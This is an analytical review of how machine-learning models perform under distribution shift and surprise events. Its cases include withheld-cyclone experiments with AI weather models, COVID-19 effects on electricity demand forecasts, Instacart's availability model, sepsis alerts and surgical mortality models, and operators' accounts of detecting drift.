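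Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 datasets commonly used to compare models for tabular data. They judged that 53 of these could contain drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a time-based split. To compare time-based splits with random ones, they made three of each, with matching sizes, from each of their own eight datasets. They trained four models 15 times on each split.

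Under the time-based splits, scores were generally worse and varied more between training runs, and the ranking of the models changed. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had a smaller lead over neural networks than it did under random splits. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that it may have benefited from information leaking between training and test cases from the same period. A model that looks up similar past cases also did relatively well under random splits, where the most similar case can be from the same day.

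The two kinds of split use different test cases, so part of the gap could be due to the later periods being harder to predict. Using three positions in time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The change in ranking is more convincing, because all four models were tested on the same cases within each split.

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built *Wild-Time*, an earlier collection of tasks with changes over longer periods. They trained models on past data and compared the models' scores on held-out cases from the training years with their scores on later years. One task is to classify American high-school yearbook portraits by gender, training on photographs from before 1970 and testing on later ones. Others use satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and the titles of research papers. Performance was 20% lower on average in the later years. None of the 13 training methods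 they tested closed the gap, including those designed for distribution shift.

Yao and colleagues chose only datasets on which performance fell substantially, so the 20% is not an estimate of how much a typical model declines. They also required the fall to be gradual and excluded sudden shifts, partly because other benchmarks already covered abrupt differences between datasets and partly because a model has a better chance of extrapolating from a gradual change.

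Later work complicates the advice to split data by time. When engineers train a neural network, they usually hold back some data, called the validation set, to decide when to stop training and which version to keep. Rubachev and colleagues used the most recent data before the test period for this. Cai and Ye instead picked the validation cases at random, and scores on the later test data improved by an average of 2.17% over 11 models. The test data still came after everything else, so this result applies only to how the earlier data is divided.

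Cai and Ye then changed one factor at a time in three of the models. Moving the training data closer to the test period improved scores by 1.62%. Making the gap between training and validation data more like the gap between training and test data added 0.59%. The original arrangement had kept the newest and most relevant data out of training. Cai and Ye recommend training on the newest data and validating on older data. This gave about the same gain as the random choice, and the results were more stable.

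Validating on older data assumes that a step back in time changes the data about as much as a step forward. Cai and Ye found roughly this pattern in most of their datasets, where trends and cycles dominated. The assumption fails if a sudden event such as a lockdown changes the data after validation, and a good validation score can't predict that.

### Withholding the strongest cyclones

The most direct way to study surprise events is to remove one kind of event from the training data and then test the model on it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* FourCastNet is an AI model that forecasts the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast further ahead. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record.

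The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and covered 1979 to 2015. Sun and colleagues measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They excluded every sample in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, roughly the level of a Category 3 cyclone on the five-step scale. This removed 25% of the data.

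A model trained on less data might do worse for that reason alone. To check this, the researchers made a control set of the same size and seasonal mix by removing random samples while keeping all the strong storms. They trained five models on each reduced set and five more on the full data, then tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. For each starting stage, each model made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions, giving 5,100 forecasts per training set.

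The models trained on the full and control sets predicted the storms fairly well, though they tended to underestimate the storms' strength. The models trained without strong storms failed. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the first two groups reached the Category 5 level of 970 hPa, about a day late. The forecasts from the third group stayed above 980 hPa, the level of a moderate Category 3 storm, for all five days. When the forecast began after a storm had become strong, these models predicted that it would weaken toward the strengths in their training data.

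The usual test scores didn't reveal the problem. All three groups were about equally accurate on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of strong cyclones, which depend mainly on large-scale winds that aren't rare. An agency that checked only these scores would have had no reason to prefer one model over another. The failure is also falsely reassuring, because the forecast shows an ordinary storm with no sign of anything unusual.

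FourCastNet did much worse without strong storms in its training data, and the main cause seems to be the missing examples rather than a failure to learn the physics of cyclones. Sun and colleagues tested the forecasts against the balance between pressure and wind that real cyclones approximately obey. Near the storm's centre, the forecasts broke this rule whether or not the training data included strong storms, so physical consistency doesn't explain the difference in performance.

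The experiment covers one model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues chose an older model that takes relatively little compute to train because they had to train 25 versions, each taking about seven days on four processors. They expect newer models that use the same learning method to share the weakness, but they didn't test this.

### Help from related storms

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help. Such storms get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat of condensing water, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. The training data included pressures of 970 hPa, but not in combination with the winds of a tropical cyclone.

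Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. Sun and colleagues trained further versions after removing strong storms from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. Both versions forecast that Category 5 storms in the missing region would intensify, and many of the forecasts reached pressures below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without that region's strong storms did about as well as the full model. The remaining gap may partly reflect having fewer strong storms in training, since the western Pacific had about 51% of the storms removed in the main experiment and the North Atlantic only about 9%.

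Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, tested the same idea on a real storm that brought 60 mm of rain to the Dubai area in 12 hours in April 2024. The highest total for that area in the models' training data was 33 mm. GraphCast and AIFS, two newer AI weather models, still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third model, FuXi, predicted only about 25 mm.

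The models could have extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai or learned from equally heavy storms of the same type elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. To find out which, they trained GraphCast further on altered data, in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. The data for Dubai stayed the same. The retrained model still predicted the winds and pressure of the 2024 storm correctly, but its rainfall forecast fell to slightly above 30 mm. Its general accuracy on 72 other dates hardly changed.

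This is good evidence that the original forecast depended on storms elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because the experiment capped rainfall instead of withholding storms. The further training therefore included wrong rainfall values for exactly the conditions in question, which would have lowered the forecast even in a model that could extrapolate from weaker storms. The cyclone experiment avoided this problem by removing the samples altogether. Sun and colleagues explain that repeating that design with GraphCast would have been very expensive.

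Training on similar events doesn't always produce accurate forecasts either. The same researchers tested GraphCast on five storms with about 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. Its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm, but its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. One likely reason is that such storms are rare. Another is that these models tend to smooth out small-scale detail, where the heaviest rain occurs. For Dubai, FuXi's forecast rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead, which suggests that smoothing caused much of its error.

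Other studies of transfer between oceans are encouraging but less controlled. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) trained a cyclone model only on the western North Pacific and tested its forecasts up to 24 hours ahead in six ocean regions. It reports significantly better results than the global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in three of them. Because the western North Pacific has the most cyclones, this shows transfer only from a region with many recorded cyclones to regions with fewer. *3DTCR* (2026) describes a similar test on two storms outside its training region, but the result is only qualitative because neither storm has detailed reference data.

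AI models are not necessarily poor at forecasting strong cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent models on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use improved on the European Centre's physics-based forecasts, and the relative improvement was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that has run live since June 2025 and predicts cyclone strength better than a specialised regional model. Its developers trained it on general weather data and a dedicated database of past cyclones. These results fit the withholding experiment, in which FourCastNet also did fairly well when its training data included strong cyclones.

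A model may be able to learn about other surprise events from events elsewhere that had the same causes. Cyclones in two oceans obey the same physics, and a weather model covers both. A sales model, however, usually covers one company, and it can learn from an earlier lockdown in another country only if its training data include that country and customers there respond in a similar way.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring shifts in a data stream

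Withholding an event from training lets researchers measure a model's error when the event arrives, but not how quickly the model recovers. To measure recovery, they use a data stream, in which the model predicts each case, receives the correct answer and updates before the next one. If they build the stream themselves, they can introduce the same change suddenly or gradually, or return the data to an earlier state.

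Suppose a model predicts demand as the average demand over the last 30 days, and demand falls from 100 to 10 with no random variation. In the gradual case, demand falls by 1 unit a day for 90 days.

| Change | Largest daily error | Days with an error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 90 | 30 | 1,395 |
| Gradual | 15.5 | 119 | 1,395 |
| Sudden return to a stored earlier state | 90 | 1 | 90 |
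| Return on a known date | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sudden and gradual falls produce the same total error, spread differently over time. In the third row, the system has kept a record of the earlier state and switches back to it after one day of large errors. If demand also varied randomly, the system would need more than one day to detect the change reliably.

Shortening the averaging window from 30 days to five speeds up recovery and reduces the total error after either fall to 270. But if daily demand varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10, the five-day average varies by about 4.5 and the 30-day average by about 1.8, so the five-day model is less accurate when average demand is steady.

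A one-day event causes errors in an averaging model both on the day itself and for as long as that day stays in the model's window. If demand falls from its usual 100 to 10 on a holiday, a model that averages the past 30 days forecasts 90 too high on the holiday and 3 too low on each of the next 30 days. The low forecast for 7 January in the German example was one of these later errors, and the holiday flag only partly corrected it.

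Yao and colleagues object that many popular constructed streams use artificial changes, such as different transformations of images of handwritten digits, which don't represent how real data change over time. In their own stream test, they trained models on data up to each point in time and tested them on the periods that followed. The average drop was again 20%, and methods built for continual learning did not do substantially better than ordinary training. Their collection excludes sudden shifts, so the test doesn't measure whether those methods would recover faster from one.

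### Surprises the experimenter already knows

Sun and colleagues could withhold strong cyclones because they had records of them and a pressure threshold to identify them. FourCastNet's inputs also included the wind and pressure fields that distinguish strong cyclones from weak ones. An unforeseen event may depend on something that no input measures. For example, a sales model from 2019 might have had no input for whether shops were allowed to open, and withholding its busiest days would not have exposed that gap.

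A staged test also leaves the rest of the system intact, so measurements arrive on time and the correct answers are available for scoring. In a blackout, the event that changes demand may also cut off the meters that record it. If it does, an experiment that changes only the weather or only the demand will underestimate how long recovery takes.

Repeating a test weakens it further, because researchers who know that a model fails on withheld cyclones can adjust the model until it passes, and by then the cyclones have influenced its design. Sun and colleagues propose adding synthetic strong storms from physics-based models to the training data. This may well improve cyclone forecasts, but it provides little evidence of how the model would handle a kind of event nobody thought to simulate.

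In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) simulate storms that never happened. They start from a real hurricane and search for small changes to the initial weather that lead a weather model to a chosen outcome. From Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, they produced a storm that turns west towards the coast of the United States, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They found similar results for four other hurricanes. The search needs a target, which for Fiona was a path like Sandy's. The method can therefore produce more extreme versions of a danger that someone can already describe, which is useful for planning. However, the synthetic storms contain any errors the weather model makes under conditions it has never been checked against.

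## How running models fared in the 2020 pandemic

In spring 2020 the pandemic caused a sudden data shift for models in hospitals, shops and power grids. Many of these models had already run through several winters and summers, so researchers can treat the pandemic as a natural experiment, an unplanned event that lets them compare a model's error in ordinary seasons with its error after a sudden shift. Most published results, though, come from running a model afterwards on recorded data rather than from live systems. Such tests give the error the model would have made but not what staff would have done about it. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes the same imbalance in research on clinical risk models generally.

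### Electricity demand in France

Électricité de France (EDF), the main French electricity supplier, forecasts demand with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate smooth effect for each input. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude tested a model of this type on recorded data. Its inputs included the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. They trained it on data from January 2012 to August 2019.

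From September 2019 to mid-March 2020, the model's mean absolute percentage error was 1.39%. That period includes the change from late summer to winter, so the model stayed accurate through a large seasonal shift. In the first month of lockdown, the error rose to 4.83%, about three and a half times higher than before. The test didn't include a version without the time-of-year input, so it can't show how much that input contributed to the low error in winter. In live use, the error of such models rose from about 1% to about 5% in the first weeks, and experts had to correct the forecasts.

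The model's forecasts were wrong partly because it had learned a sharp rise in demand from Sunday to Monday. During lockdown every day resembled a Saturday, so the rise was much smaller and the forecast for Monday was too high. When Obst and colleagues adjusted the model to the new data, only the coefficients for past demand changed noticeably, with the Monday coefficient falling and the Saturday one rising.

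They compared several ways of adapting the model:

| Method | 1 Sept to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Corrections learned from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break on 16 March | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
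| Weighted mix of 12 forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The Kalman filter keeps the shape of each effect but scales it by a factor that it updates after every observation. In the version with a break, Obst and colleagues set the filter to allow for a large change in these factors on 16 March, so it gave much more weight to the first observations after that date. This reduced the error from 3.66% to 2.73%. The improvement depended on a person knowing the date of the shift, which is easy when a government announces a lockdown.

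None of this helps on the first day, when there are no French observations to learn from. But Italy had locked down a week earlier, so Obst and colleagues measured how the coefficients of an Italian model had changed and applied the same changes, scaled for size, to the French model. Over the first two days, the adjusted French model had a root mean squared error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the original model and 2,674 for the Kalman filter with a break. Examples from elsewhere made up for missing local ones, as with cyclones in another ocean. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and by May the borrowed corrections were making the forecasts worse.

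The Saturday rule did worse than the original model in both lockdown periods. Including it still lowered the mix's error in the first month, from 3.01% to 2.54%, because it predicted too little demand while the other methods predicted too much. A live system would have had somewhat larger errors than all of these, since the tests used actual temperatures instead of the weather forecasts available at the time.

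Figures from live forecasts are less clear. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compares the forecast errors that grid operators published for a sample of days in April 2019 and April 2020. On average, California's forecasts were 1.28% too high in 2019 and 5.39% too high in 2020, even after a month of manual corrections. Germany's were 3.51% too low in 2019 and 2.49% too high in 2020. The paper describes the errors as much larger in 2020 in both places, but Germany's average error was smaller that year. Errors on single days may still have grown, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average.

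### Inputs that measured the lockdown

A lockdown changes electricity demand because people stop travelling to work and shops close. Mobility data from phones reflect these changes, unlike date and temperature. Google and Apple began publishing such data in 2020, showing how much people in each region travelled or visited workplaces and shops compared with early that year.

Chen and colleagues used these data to forecast demand a day ahead in 12 regions of the United States and Europe. They trained four versions of a neural network and tested all of them on recorded data from the first half of May 2020.

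| Version | Training period | Average error, 12 regions | Error for France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2018 and 2019 | 11.4% | 22.7% |
| Retrained | 15 February to 30 April 2020 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| Retrained with mobility data | 15 February to 30 April 2020 | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| With mobility data, trained jointly with other regions | 15 February to 30 April 2020 | 3.1% | 4.1% |

Retraining on eleven weeks of recent data increased the error in 7 of the 12 regions. Adding mobility data for the same weeks halved the average error. This comparison is fairly clean because the two versions differed only in the mobility data. In the last version, similar regions shared the first layers of the network, so each region's forecasts could draw on data from places at a different stage of lockdown.

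The comparison with the original network is less convincing, because that network's 22.7% error for France is far above the 3.12% that Obst and colleagues found for an unadapted model from mid-April to early June. Even the best version with mobility data did worse, at 4.1%. The two tests covered different dates and used different weather data, but a gap this large suggests that the original network poorly represented the models that utilities used. The test was also short, and the first two retrained versions already did much worse in its second week than in its first.

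Mobility data also improved forecasts in other tests. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) left existing forecasting models unchanged and added a simple linear correction based on mobility, fitted to the models' recent errors. This reduced the error by roughly 25 to 40%, or 2 to 4 percentage points. Mobility worked better than case counts or electricity prices in every test. A likely reason is that case counts measure the spread of the disease, while electricity demand depends on whether people go to work.

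The mobility data covered almost no time before the lockdowns. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) used demand records from earlier years and filled the missing mobility values with zeros, meaning no change from normal. A model trained only on those earlier rows would have learned nothing about the effect of mobility, because the value never changed. Older mobility records covering Sundays and public holidays, when people also travel less, could have helped, but they may be hard to obtain. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (2023) describes mobility as a good proxy for how many people occupy a building or city, but notes that varied mobility data are scarce.

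Mobility data can't give advance warning of a lockdown. No mobility forecasts existed in 2020, so Chen and colleagues predicted the next day's electricity demand from the current day's mobility, which is still normal just before a lockdown. But once the model has learned how mobility relates to demand, planners can enter mobility values for situations that haven't happened yet. For Seattle in January 2021, the model predicted a winter peak more than 300 megawatts lower if mobility stayed at its May 2020 level than if it recovered to 90% of normal.

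### Instacart's 61%

Instacart, an American company whose shoppers collect groceries from stores and deliver them, uses a model to predict whether an item will be on the shelf, so that customers can choose a replacement in advance. In March 2020 people began stockpiling toilet paper, hand sanitiser and eggs, and the predictions became unreliable. A measure of performance fell from 93% to 61%, according to the Fortune article *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020).

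Vanian describes this measure as "a metric used to evaluate how many items are found at a store". *How COVID-19 has infected AI models* (Deshpande, 2020), published that December, calls it the model's accuracy rate. That article was written for Domino Data Lab, which sells software for managing such models. The two measures may not be the same. Suppose the model lists 100 items as available and the shopper normally finds 93 of them. If panic buying empties the shelves, the shopper might find only 61. A rule that listed every item as available would also score much worse that month. Some of the fall could therefore reflect the shortage itself. Vanian gives no formula for the metric, and later in his article he too treats it as a measure of how often the model is correct.

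Instacart's engineers cut the model's training data from several weeks to at most ten days, updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and adjusted the settings that control training. By June the metric had recovered to about 85%. Nobody ran the old version alongside the new one, and stores had been restocking in the meantime, so the recovery can't be credited to the ten-day window alone. Conditions were still changing in the week before the article appeared, when protests over the killing of George Floyd affected what people bought and which stores were open.

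The engineers could use such a short window because their system received a large amount of feedback almost at once, which few other systems do. Each time a shopper marks an item as found or not found, the company gains a labelled example, and the model covers hundreds of millions of items.

*How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* attributes rapid changes in stock to supply-chain disruption and labour shortages, and acknowledges that Instacart's model had struggled to keep up. One of the three components in Instacart's later redesign tracks an item's usual availability over 7 to 180 days. The return to longer records suggests that the ten-day window was an emergency measure, not a better setting for normal times.

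### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score from a patient's records and alerts staff when the score is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) counted the alerts that the live scores would produce at a common threshold, with at most one per patient per day.

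Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 953 of 10,159 patients a day, or 9%, set off an alert. Three weeks after the first cases, 1,363 of 6,634 did, or 21%. Alerts had risen by 43% while the number of patients had fallen by 35%.

Hospitals had postponed planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This can account for only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the others would have produced 953 alerts, or 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from sicker new patients, from the model responding differently to COVID-19, or from both.

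The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Nurses had complained of too many alerts. Their complaints are good evidence that the alerts had become a burden, but not that they were wrong, because Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (2023), Shappell, Klompas and colleagues found that 28.2% of patients admitted with the virus to five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022 had sepsis caused by it. In the first months of that period, a third of the patients with this kind of sepsis died.

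Many of the extra sepsis alerts may have been correct but of little use, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections, and staff on COVID-19 wards already knew their patients were in danger. Switching the alerts off was also a risk, since patients continued to develop bacterial sepsis. The available figures don't show whether the pause did more good than harm.

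### Deaths after surgery in Munich

In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (2023), Andonov, Ulm and colleagues used records from a university hospital in Munich to predict which surgical patients would die, using only information available before the operation. They trained the models on patients treated from June 2014 to March 2020 and tested them on records from later phases of the pandemic.

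Andonov and colleagues reported two main measures, AUROC and AUPR. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. AUPR averages the model's precision, the share of flagged patients who die, over the possible thresholds for flagging a patient. Random guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC and, because about 1% of patients died, about 0.01 on AUPR. The table gives the results for XGBoost and for a second version that they retrained after adding patients from the first wave.

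| Test period | Original AUROC | Original AUPR | Retrained AUROC | Retrained AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 0.951 | 0.144 | – | – |
| April to May 2020 (first wave) | 0.914 | 0.074 | – | – |
| June to September 2020 | 0.931 | 0.150 | 0.907 | 0.052 |
| October 2020 to May 2021 (second wave) | 0.944 | 0.177 | 0.942 | 0.174 |
| June to October 2021 | 0.944 | 0.118 | 0.937 | 0.136 |

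In the first wave, the original model's AUPR halved while its AUROC barely fell. This can happen when deaths are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients die, and a model flags 7 of them along with 20 survivors. Its precision is 7/27, or 26%. If it flags 40 survivors instead of 20, precision falls to 15%, but the share of survivors flagged rises only from 2% to 4%. AUROC depends on that share, so it hardly changes.

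Something similar happened in Munich. At a fixed threshold, the model flagged 77% of the patients who died in the first wave, compared with 72% before the pandemic. It also raised more false alarms while intensive-care beds were scarce, flagging 10.6% of survivors, up from 7.3%.

The first wave included only 22 deaths among 2,251 patients, so these figures are uncertain. Andonov and colleagues report an AUPR of 0.074, with a range of 0.064 to 0.086. A simple formula gives a range that narrow if it counts all 2,251 patients equally, but AUPR depends mainly on where the 22 deaths fall in the ranking, so the real uncertainty is probably much larger.

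### Retraining too early

The original model recovered after the first wave without retraining, as the hospital returned to its usual mix of operations. The retrained version did worse than the original from June to September. Andonov and colleagues concluded that engineers shouldn't retrain too early when a change may be temporary. They suggested running the old and new versions side by side for a while.

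The advice is sensible and agrees with Webb and colleagues' warning about adapting to one-day events, but the evidence for it is weak. Patients from the first wave made up only about 2% of the new training data, which seems too few to hurt performance so much. Andonov and colleagues also tuned the second model from scratch, and it used 275 inputs where the first had used 587, so the difference in performance may come from the tuning.

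The June to September result also appears to cover only some of the patients. Andonov and colleagues report that the retrained model flagged 46.2% of the patients who died (95% confidence interval 19.2% to 74.9%). Those figures match 6 of 13 deaths, but the hospital recorded 61 deaths in those months.

### Training methods meant to prevent decay

Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) followed up at the same hospital in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, asking whether a different training method could have protected the models in advance. Using software that builds and tunes models automatically, they trained 269 models on 102,666 surgical cases from June 2014 to December 2019. They then compared the models' results on recorded data from January to March 2020 with those from April and May.

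The average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87, and the average AUPR fell about 69%, from 0.22 to 0.07. However, the average AUPR on held-out cases from 2014 to 2019 was only 0.12, so January to March 2020 was an unusually good quarter. Measured against the earlier years, the drop in AUPR is closer to 40%. Testing 269 models doesn't make the result much more certain, because all of them were tested on the same 22 deaths that Andonov and colleagues had already studied.

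Kagerbauer and colleagues tried three separate changes to the training: giving older data less weight, using only data from the last six months before 2020, and rescaling the numerical inputs to a common average and spread. None prevented the decline. Their test of the first method may not be fair because, as they describe it, they multiplied the input values themselves by a factor that grew with time, whereas the usual method changes how much each case counts in training.

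All three methods failed, as theory predicts. Each uses only data from before the pandemic, so none adds an example of a hospital that has cancelled its planned operations. The six-month method also reduced the training data to about 11,000 cases, and most of the resulting models had a lower AUPR even before the pandemic.

### Models that held up

The surgical models kept an AUROC near 0.9 in the first wave, partly because that measure is insensitive and partly because their main inputs still predicted surgical risk. Age was the most important input in every version of the XGBoost model, and other inputs reflected blood tests and general health. An 80-year-old with a severe infection faces a high risk from surgery with or without a lockdown. Sales models have no comparably stable input, since customers can change what they buy within days.

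A cancer model supports this explanation. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* drew on American registry data to predict death within a year of diagnosis for a common type of lung cancer, using only information available at diagnosis. On later patients, the model reached an AUROC of 0.840, and its predicted risks still matched the observed death rates without adjustment. Of the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1.9% died within the year, compared with 81.8% of the tenth with the highest. Treatment delays persisted through the period, but the state of the disease at diagnosis apparently still predicted survival well.

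The largest study examines a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses each week to score more than 5 million people's risk of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for December of each year from 2016 to 2020 and checked them against outcomes by the following March. Using the same months every year removes the effect of the season. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who entered hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which Kolla and colleagues describe as a loss of performance.

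Most of that loss in precision came from a fall in the share of all veterans who entered hospital or died, from 3.8% to 3.0%. The model still ranked veterans almost as well as before. The top tenth, which the system always flags, included about 48% of those who entered hospital or died at both ends of the period. If that 48% had stayed exactly the same, the fall in the overall rate alone would have reduced precision to about 14.4%.

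The timing also makes it unlikely that the pandemic caused the whole decline. Precision fell most between the scores of December 2018 and December 2019, from about 18.4% to 15.7%. The outcome period for the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, so only its last few weeks overlapped with the pandemic. Kolla and colleagues compared 2016 with 2018 for the period before the pandemic and 2019 with 2020 for the pandemic, so neither comparison includes the drop from 2018 to 2019.

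### Other changes in the same weeks

Differences between patients before and during the pandemic don't always result from the pandemic. In Munich, doctors left out a standard rating of the patient's general health in 29% of cases before the pandemic but only 20% in the first wave. Andonov and colleagues suggest that anaesthetists began to record it more carefully when the pandemic started. But in Kagerbauer and colleagues' data, the rating was already missing in only 16% of cases from January to March 2020. The share of rated patients with severe disease had also reached 25% by then, up from a long-run average of 20%, and it rose only to 26% in the first wave. Much of the apparently sudden shift had therefore happened gradually. Neither study compared April and May 2020 with the same months of 2019, which would have separated the effect of the pandemic from gradual and seasonal changes.

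Some changes came with the pandemic, but their effects are hard to separate. *Expected and observed in‐hospital mortality in heart failure patients* reports that German hospitals admitted fewer people with heart failure early in the pandemic, and that those admitted were sicker and more of them died. To find out whether care had also become worse, the researchers compared actual deaths with a model's predictions. This works only if the model is still reliable. More deaths than predicted could mean worse care, or that the model underestimates the risk of the new patients.

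Changes in testing also cause problems because they alter who appears in the data. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* examined models that detect the virus from routine blood tests. The models' scores changed when the researchers removed pre-pandemic patients from the test set. Doctors had suspected the remaining uninfected patients of having COVID-19, and some had typical symptoms, so they were probably harder to tell apart from infected patients. Different scores for the same model can also move in opposite directions. Andonov and colleagues describe an emergency-department model by Duckworth and colleagues whose AUROC fell during the pandemic while its AUPR rose, because doctors were admitting a larger share of patients.

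Published cases are also a selective sample. The Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, quotes the consultancy Pactera Edge: "automation is in tailspin". Other people described systems that still worked, but only just, with an occasional manual correction. A consultancy that repairs AI systems hears mostly from clients whose systems have broken, and journalists have little reason to write about a forecast that stayed accurate. Academic researchers have a similar incentive to study models that declined. Nobody can calculate what share of models failed, because there is no list of all those running in March 2020.

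## What operators report about sudden shifts

Researchers can also study sudden shifts by asking the people who run machine-learning models what went wrong, who noticed it and how long it took to find the cause.

### Telling a fault from a change in the world

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people who build, run or oversee machine-learning systems. The participants worked at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. In sessions of about an hour, they described real incidents, including how each problem was discovered and how they had traced it.

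Participants found shifts easier to detect than to explain. In six of the seven sessions, they said they tracked their models' predictions for unusual changes. One team expects its model to answer yes in about 5% of cases and would take a jump to 20% as a clear sign that something was wrong with either the population or the model. In five sessions, participants described struggling to tell technical faults from harmless shifts. "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down," one participant said of the metrics.

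A broken data pipeline and a real change in customers' behaviour can have the same effect on a model's inputs. Faulty data was the most common kind of failure and came up in six sessions. At one company, a filter removed a quarter of the data for months before anyone noticed. At another, staff spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in the software that collects the data.

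Some teams use rules of thumb to judge sudden shifts. One is to treat a shift as serious only if several signals change together, such as the number of missing values in an input and the distribution of the predictions. Teams also compare groups of customers, because a change in every group at once suggests an internal fault, whereas a national holiday affects sales in only one country. In one incident, every group changed at once because a system that supplied the model's data had failed.

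These rules suit ordinary faults but could mislead a team during a surprise event. A pandemic changes behaviour in many countries at once, so it would look like an internal fault when the team compares countries. It also may not produce missing values, so a team that waits for both signals might ignore it.

Participants in two sessions said their teams ask business analysts whether a season, a marketing campaign or a disruption explains a shift, because the analysts watch the live data and know what the company is doing. The teams had no systematic record of outside events, so their software couldn't match an alert to a known cause, and each alert required a conversation. A shared calendar of holidays and campaigns could replace much of this. For unexpected events, the analysts' main advantage is that they also follow the news.

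Automatic retraining is risky without such advice. A participant from a financial technology company said that its models often retrain on a temporary event and then lose accuracy when the event passes. Webb and colleagues warned about this problem. The participant gave no figures for the loss.

Leest and colleagues relied on participants' accounts and didn't examine dashboards, alert settings or incident records. They also recruited partly through their own contacts and online groups for engineers who run such systems, so the participants may take more interest in monitoring than most. The session counts suggest which problems are widespread, but six organisations are too few to estimate what share of companies have them.

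### Mapping a shift to its source

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) also propose a way to make this investigation more systematic. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* describes a diagram that shows which quantities cause which others, both inside a machine-learning system and in the world around it. Their example is a company that predicts which customers are likely to leave, chooses some of them to contact, and ranks the promotions it could offer. Arrows in the map run from customers' characteristics to their activity, then to the recorded data, and then to predictions and decisions.

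If the promotion rankings shift, the company works backwards along the arrows to find the part of the system where the change began, which determines which team should investigate. That team looks for a component that could have caused the change, such as an out-of-date table or a new version of the software. If nothing internal explains the shift, data scientists look for an external cause, such as a service outage.

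Several things may change at once, so the researchers suggest calculating how much each contributed. Every quantity X in the map has a mechanism, P(X | direct causes of X), which gives the distribution of X given those causes. The calculation swaps mechanisms between an earlier and a later period, one at a time, and measures the effect of each swap.

Suppose that last week half of a company's customers were young, and that young customers opened its app 10 times on average and older ones 4 times. This week 80% of the customers are young, but recorded activity has halved in both groups.

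| Age mix | Activity in each age group | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's | Last week's | 7.0 |
| This week's | Last week's | 8.8 |
| Last week's | This week's | 3.5 |
| This week's | This week's | 4.4 |

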